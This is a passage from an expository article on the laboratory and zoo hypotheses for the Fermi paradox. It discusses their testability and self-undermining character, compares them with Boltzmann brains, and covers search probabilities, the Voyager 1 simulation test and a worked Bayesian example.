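The lack of radio signals is not a serious problem for the hypothesis. Kuiper and Morris pointed out that civilizations might code their messages in ways we would not recognize. Physical evidence would be harder to hide. All machinery gives off waste heat, which astronomers have begun to look for around other stars. Crawford adds that a civilization with industry in space would produce vast amounts of debris, and that starlight would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Some could drift into the Solar System even if it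 were closed to visitors. The living planets on which the civilizations evolved would also be difficult to conceal.

Each of these problems gets worse as the number of civilizations grows. A few old civilizations might live quietly and use little energy, but if there were millions, every one would have to do so. The experimenters could instead fake the sky, as in the planetarium hypothesis, but that would require a much larger deception. Experimenters in our own Galaxy also could not stop civilizations in other galaxies from transmitting, though they might block the signals on arrival. Kuiper thought it quite probable that an advanced civilization had spread throughout the Andromeda galaxy and might be beaming signals at us.

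### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

Despite these difficulties, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) consider deliberate hiding one of only two serious answers to the Fermi paradox. After reviewing the proposed answers in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?*, they concluded that either technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are hiding from us. They think humanity may be able to tell which answer is right within the next half-century. The laboratory hypothesis falls under the second answer.

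They defend hiding without much enthusiasm. As Centauri Dreams explains, they keep it on the list because they find the other ways of reconciling many civilizations with the silence even worse. They also consider Ronald Bracewell's idea of a "pre-emptive" first civilization that sets the rules for everyone after it, much as in Hair's model.

Barlow's classification includes a third possible answer, that civilizations arise but none lasts long enough to reach us. He observes that this works only if all of them are short-lived, so it has its own defector problem. He also says the zoo hypothesis is deeply unpopular, and suspects this is partly because it offends human dignity. The only objection to the absence of other civilizations, he says, is that it is uninteresting.

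In his 2026 paper, Crawford leans toward the view that civilizations are rare. He doubts that many civilizations would all follow the same rules. If he is right, hiding can't explain the silence when civilizations are common, which is when the silence most needs explaining. The same argument applies to the laboratory hypothesis, unless one civilization is strong enough to make the others comply. If there are only a few civilizations, secrecy is easier, but the silence is also less surprising, so there is less need for an experiment to explain it.

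The laboratory hypothesis therefore explains the silence best if one very old civilization has controlled its rivals, or has had none, and has protected Earth since the microbial stage. Nothing in physics rules this out. The alternative explanation, that civilizations are rare, requires only one sufficiently improbable step between chemistry and technology, and biologists have several candidates, including the origin of life and the evolution of complex cells.

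## Whether the hypothesis can be tested, and whether it undermines itself

Ball gave three reasons in 1973 for keeping the laboratory hypothesis out of science, and Felton quotes all of them. The hypothesis makes no predictions, leads nowhere, and "immediately calls into question the premises on which it is based." The first two would make it useless to a working scientist, but it could still be true. The third is more serious because it suggests that anyone who accepts the hypothesis loses the reasons for accepting it.

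Ball expanded on this complaint in 1985, writing that if advanced civilizations are interfering in our affairs, we can't trust our experiments and observations, and science loses its foundation. He applied this argument to occasional interference as well as to the laboratory hypothesis, and he repeated that an unscientific hypothesis is not necessarily wrong.

The complaint that the laboratory hypothesis makes no predictions holds if the experimenters are free to reveal themselves. Ball's brief description of the laboratory does not require them to hide, and researchers who wanted to know how a civilization reacts to visitors from space would eventually stage a visit. Since the hypothesis then fits both an empty sky and an alien visit, it predicts neither. A laboratory that depends on secrecy does predict silence, at least until the experiment ends or enters a new stage. Ball made a similar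 prediction from the zoo hypothesis: we will never find the aliens, because they don't want us to and can prevent it.

### How the hypothesis could undermine itself

Spelled out, the complaint about premises is an argument in five steps:

1. Astronomy and biology give us reason to think that old civilizations exist. Planets are common, many are older than Earth, and life appeared early here.
2. Suppose that one of these civilizations is experimenting on us.
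3. The experimenters could then have falsified the evidence from astronomy and biology.
4. We can't find out whether they did, because they could falsify the results of any check.
5. If we accept the hypothesis, we therefore lose the evidence that made it plausible.

A hypothesis of this kind undermines itself because, if true, it removes the grounds for believing it. Aliens could still be experimenting on us even if we have no good reason to think so.

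Even if the experimenters could falsify our evidence, it doesn't follow that we can't trust it. A technician could falsify a blood test, but patients still rely on blood tests because technicians rarely do. Whether the hypothesis undermines itself depends on how likely the experimenters would be to falsify the particular facts that suggest they exist, and that likelihood depends on the kind of laboratory.

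In an observational laboratory, the experimenters have no reason to tamper with fossils or the ages of stars. They would still have to hide their own activities, and Crawford suggests that hidden civilizations might disguise theirs as natural phenomena. He quotes Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which astronomers must treat every source as natural unless it is clearly artificial. The more theories they have, the harder it is to prove that a signal is deliberate. Some of our astrophysics might therefore be mistaken. But this disguise would only remove signs of the aliens, not alter planets or fossils, so the argument fails against an observational laboratory.

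The hypothesis that Earth is an observational laboratory makes almost exactly the same predictions as the hypothesis that it is a zoo. Even an asteroid impact might not distinguish them. Zookeepers who wanted nature to take its course would have allowed the impact that wiped out most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and experimenters might have too.

Ball's objection applies in full to experimenters who keep altering events. They are much harder to test for, because they might also alter what our instruments record. If they want to know how a civilization behaves when it believes it is alone, the obvious thing to tamper with is our view of the sky.

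Some interventions would do less damage to the case for the aliens' existence. If they only nudged a few politicians toward peace, our telescopes would still work normally and the case would stand. We couldn't check that they had stopped at politics, so we would have to assume it. But all science assumes that nobody is secretly tampering with the instruments, and scientists don't usually consider this a serious weakness.

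If the experimenters intervened only at the start, by putting the first microorganisms on Earth, our astronomy would also be sound, but part of our biology would be unreliable. The early appearance of life on Earth would no longer be a sign that life begins easily, as people often take it to be, because its timing would depend on when the microorganisms were delivered. This would weaken the case for a Galaxy full of civilizations, but the laboratory hypothesis could still be true because it requires only one.

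### A comparison with Boltzmann brains

Cosmologists have a more extreme example of the same problem. In some models, the universe lasts so long that random fluctuations occasionally assemble a conscious observer out of near-empty space, complete with false memories. Physicists call them Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that our region of the universe might be a fluctuation. One is extremely unlikely to appear at any given place and time. But Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, explains that they could vastly outnumber ordinary observers if the universe lasts much longer than 10^(10^66) years.

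Carroll argues that we cannot rule out being random fluctuations by observation. Astronomers can repeatedly detect the faint afterglow of the Big Bang with radio telescopes, but in a universe dominated by such fluctuations, almost everyone who remembers making this check is a fluctuation too. Their knowledge of physics is also random, including the physics that led them to believe in Boltzmann brains.

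Carroll calls these models "cognitively unstable," because they cannot be true and justifiably believed at the same time. He accepts that he can't show they are false, and that no evidence could noticeably reduce their probability. He instead sets their prior probability, the probability before considering the evidence, at zero or very close to it.

The laboratory hypothesis is usually less self-undermining than the Boltzmann brain models Carroll rejects. In a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains, almost everyone with our memories is wrong about the past. Experimenters might deceive us, but they might also want to see what we conclude from accurate evidence. The hypothesis undermines itself as badly as those models only if the experimenters routinely fake our scientific evidence.

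Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that the models are unstable but thinks Carroll's argument is unnecessary. He says conventional Bayesian reasoning, which updates the probability of each theory according to how well it predicts the evidence, is enough to reject them. This reasoning is less useful against the laboratory hypothesis, because secret experimenters would produce exactly the silence we observe.

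Physicists and philosophers are still arguing about Boltzmann brains. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026), who are opponents, debate a solution that denies that the external world is fundamental. Defenders of the laboratory hypothesis will probably prefer a less drastic solution, since their hypothesis needs a world for the experimenters to live in.

### What a search could show

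Ball called the zoo hypothesis falsifiable but not confirmable by future observations. Webb says we can't readily falsify it, but the two disagree less than they seem to. Discovering aliens who were making no attempt to hide would refute the hypothesis, and Webb notes that flying saucers would too, if they were spacecraft. But no failed search can refute it, and every search so far has failed. Webb compares the hypothesis to claiming that there is no evidence of fairies in his garden because they turn invisible whenever anyone looks.

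Even the discovery of aliens might not persuade a determined defender to give up the hypothesis. James Deardorff proposed a "leaky embargo," in which aliens contact only people whom scientists and governments will not believe. This makes the zoo hypothesis compatible with reports of flying saucers, but even harder to test. A defender of the laboratory hypothesis could similarly say that meeting aliens was the next stage of the experiment.

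Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, try to separate the parts of the zoo hypothesis that science can investigate. In their testable version, aliens have sent small robotic probes without deliberately hiding them. We may have missed the probes because they would be only 1 to 10 meters across and we have not looked hard enough. In the untestable version, the aliens hide on purpose, and we can imagine any technology that would keep them hidden. The two researchers compare this version to a faith-based system and set it aside, though they accept that it could be true.

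They also calculate how much a failed search should tell us. Suppose we start with even odds that a region contains a probe, and search a fraction f of it well enough to find one. If we find nothing, the probability that there are no probes is:

P = 1 / (2 − f)

The probability that a place contains no alien artifacts is 0.5 before any search and rises to 1 after a complete search that finds none. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu estimated in 2011 that humans had adequately searched at least 70 percent of Earth, at most half of the Moon's surface and at most 10 percent of the surface of Mars. The probability is therefore at least 0.77 for Earth, at most 0.67 for the Moon and at most 0.53 for Mars. In the asteroid belt and beyond, the fraction searched was a thousandth or less, so the probability was still about 0.5.

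The formula assumes that we would recognize a probe if we looked in the right place. If any alien probes would be perfectly camouflaged, we will find nothing whether or not they are there, and the probability will stay at 0.5 however long we search. The laboratory hypothesis has the same problem if the experiment depends on secrecy.

The experimenters might still make mistakes. Crawford suggests searching the soil of the Moon and planets for alien industrial debris that drifted there, such as micron-sized pieces of unusual alloys. Another hint would be a Galaxy with many planets rich in life but no sign of technology. He points out that a planet like Earth could in principle produce technological species dozens of times over a billion years or more, so their complete absence would be suspicious. Their absence might also mean that the step from complex life to technology is extremely difficult,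 and telling these explanations apart could eventually require sending probes to other stars.

Neither discovery would show that Earth is a laboratory. A speck of alloy would be good evidence that somebody manufactured it, but its makers could have been zookeepers, experimenters or a civilization that died out before anyone on Earth could have noticed it.

### Inviting the aliens to reply

*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015) suggests that, instead of searching for alien observers, we use ordinary radio and television stations to broadcast an invitation to them. Observers of human civilization would presumably monitor our broadcasts, which leak into space. Estimates of how far away a sufficiently large antenna could detect those broadcasts range from about 25 to 100 light-years. Repeating the message on many stations and frequencies would make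 it more likely to stand out.

De Magalhães considers this safer than beaming a message at distant stars, because the stations are already broadcasting and aliens who are watching us already know where we are. He also prefers it to an earlier invitation on a website, which would work only if aliens could use the internet. He wants the message to mention the zoo hypothesis, ask for help with humanity's survival and suggest an easy way to reply.

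He thinks a reply is unlikely. If none came, there might be nobody listening, or the aliens might have missed the message or chosen to ignore it. If the message had explicitly asked for help, that last possibility would be more uncomfortable, because they would have decided not to help us. He accepts that silence would not show that nobody is watching.

Silence would be even weaker evidence against the laboratory hypothesis than against the zoo hypothesis. Zookeepers waiting for us to make contact first might answer an invitation, so silence would count slightly against that version of the zoo. Experimenters in the middle of a study would have a strong reason not to answer, because a reply would contaminate it. A message to them might do better to ask to withdraw from the experiment, as human research subjects normally can.

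A reply from aliens would solve the Fermi paradox and be evidence against an ongoing experiment that depended on secrecy. But it could also mean that the experiment was over, or that its purpose had been to see how long we took to ask. The aliens might then explain the experiment, as psychologists often do after deceiving their subjects. This is probably the best way to confirm the laboratory hypothesis, though we would have to trust aliens who had deceived us for our entire history.

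### Why the planetarium is easier to test

Baxter found a way to test part of the planetarium hypothesis, although it sounds wilder than the laboratory hypothesis. He considered how much energy aliens would need to create a perfect simulation, one that no experiment could distinguish from reality.

The calculation uses a limit discovered by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. An object with a mass of M kilograms and a radius of R meters can contain at most this much information:

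I = 2.5 × 10^43 × M × R bits

For a hydrogen atom, the limit is about a million bits. For a human being it is about 10^45. Thermodynamics then gives the energy needed to simulate an object of a given size and mass. Webb reports the results for three grades of civilization on a scale devised by the astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev:

| Civilization | Energy available | What it could simulate perfectly |
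|---|---|---|
| Type I | That of a planet | About 10,000 square kilometers of Earth's surface, to a height of 1 kilometer |
| Type II | That of a star | Enough to fool Columbus, but perhaps not Captain Cook |
| Type III | That of a galaxy | A region with a radius of about 100 astronomical units (AU) |

When Webb wrote, the Voyager 1 spacecraft was 127 astronomical units (AU) away, or 127 times the average distance from Earth to the Sun. It had not hit a wall painted black, so he concluded that we do not live in a perfect simulation. According to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, the spacecraft was due to reach a distance of one light-day (25.9 billion kilometers, or about 173 AU) on November 18, 2026. *Voyager 1 reaches one light-day from Earth* (Boucher, 2026) reports that NASA heard back from it the next day.

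This is good but not conclusive evidence against a perfect simulation by a civilization with the energy of one galaxy. The limit of 100 AU is a rough estimate, and Voyager 1 has exceeded it by less than a factor of two. An imperfect simulation, which would need less energy, could also leave out the spacecraft and fake its weak radio signal. Boucher adds that Voyager 1 had sent no science data since November 14. That might look suspicious, but a spacecraft launched in 1977 could malfunction for more ordinary reasons.

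A stronger test will take much longer. Baxter calculated that no conceivable generator could produce a perfect simulation containing a human culture about 100 light-years across. At its present speed, Voyager 1 would need about 1.8 million years to travel that far.

The test works because Baxter specified what the aliens are trying to do and set a limit on their energy. Nobody has done this for the laboratory hypothesis. Experimenters who hid behind a planetarium would face the same energy limits, but those who just stayed out of sight would not. Baxter's test also assumes that the builders obey the physics we observe. If they invented that physics for us to observe, Bekenstein's limit need not apply to them, and the self-undermining problem returns.

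### How much the silence should count

The silence gives the laboratory hypothesis little support, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are only three possibilities. Before considering the silence, we give the laboratory a probability of 0.001, the absence of anyone else 0.3, and common civilizations that don't try to hide 0.699. Either of the first two would guarantee silence. Suppose that under the third, the chance of seeing no sign of anyone is 0.01.

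To update the probabilities, we multiply each prior by the probability of silence and divide by the total, which is 0.308:

| Possibility | Prior | Probability of silence | Prior × probability of silence | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| No one else | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.974 |
| Common, unhidden aliens | 0.699 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.023 |

The silence makes the laboratory hypothesis about three times as likely as before, because it nearly rules out aliens who don't hide. But it also makes it about three times as likely that we are alone, which remains 300 times more likely than the laboratory hypothesis. More failed searches would not change this ratio, since we would expect them to fail in either case.

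The result depends heavily on the priors, and nobody knows what they should be. Someone who started with a prior of 0.1 for the laboratory hypothesis and 0.3 for the hypothesis that we are alone would end up taking the laboratory hypothesis quite seriously. But a low prior is reasonable, because the laboratory hypothesis requires many things to be true at once. Carroll's approach would reduce the prior to almost zero for any version in which the experimenters routinely falsify our science.

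A low prior also limits how much the self-undermining argument matters. If someone gives the laboratory hypothesis a probability of 0.001, it should lower their confidence in astronomy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The argument becomes a serious problem only for someone already fairly confident that we are in a laboratory.

Changing the ratio of 300 to 1 would require evidence that is more likely if experimenters exist than if we are alone. Crawford's alloy specks would qualify, provided that "alone" means nobody else has ever built anything. They would also support the zoo hypothesis and the possibility of extinct civilizations, so only part of the increase in probability would go to the laboratory hypothesis.
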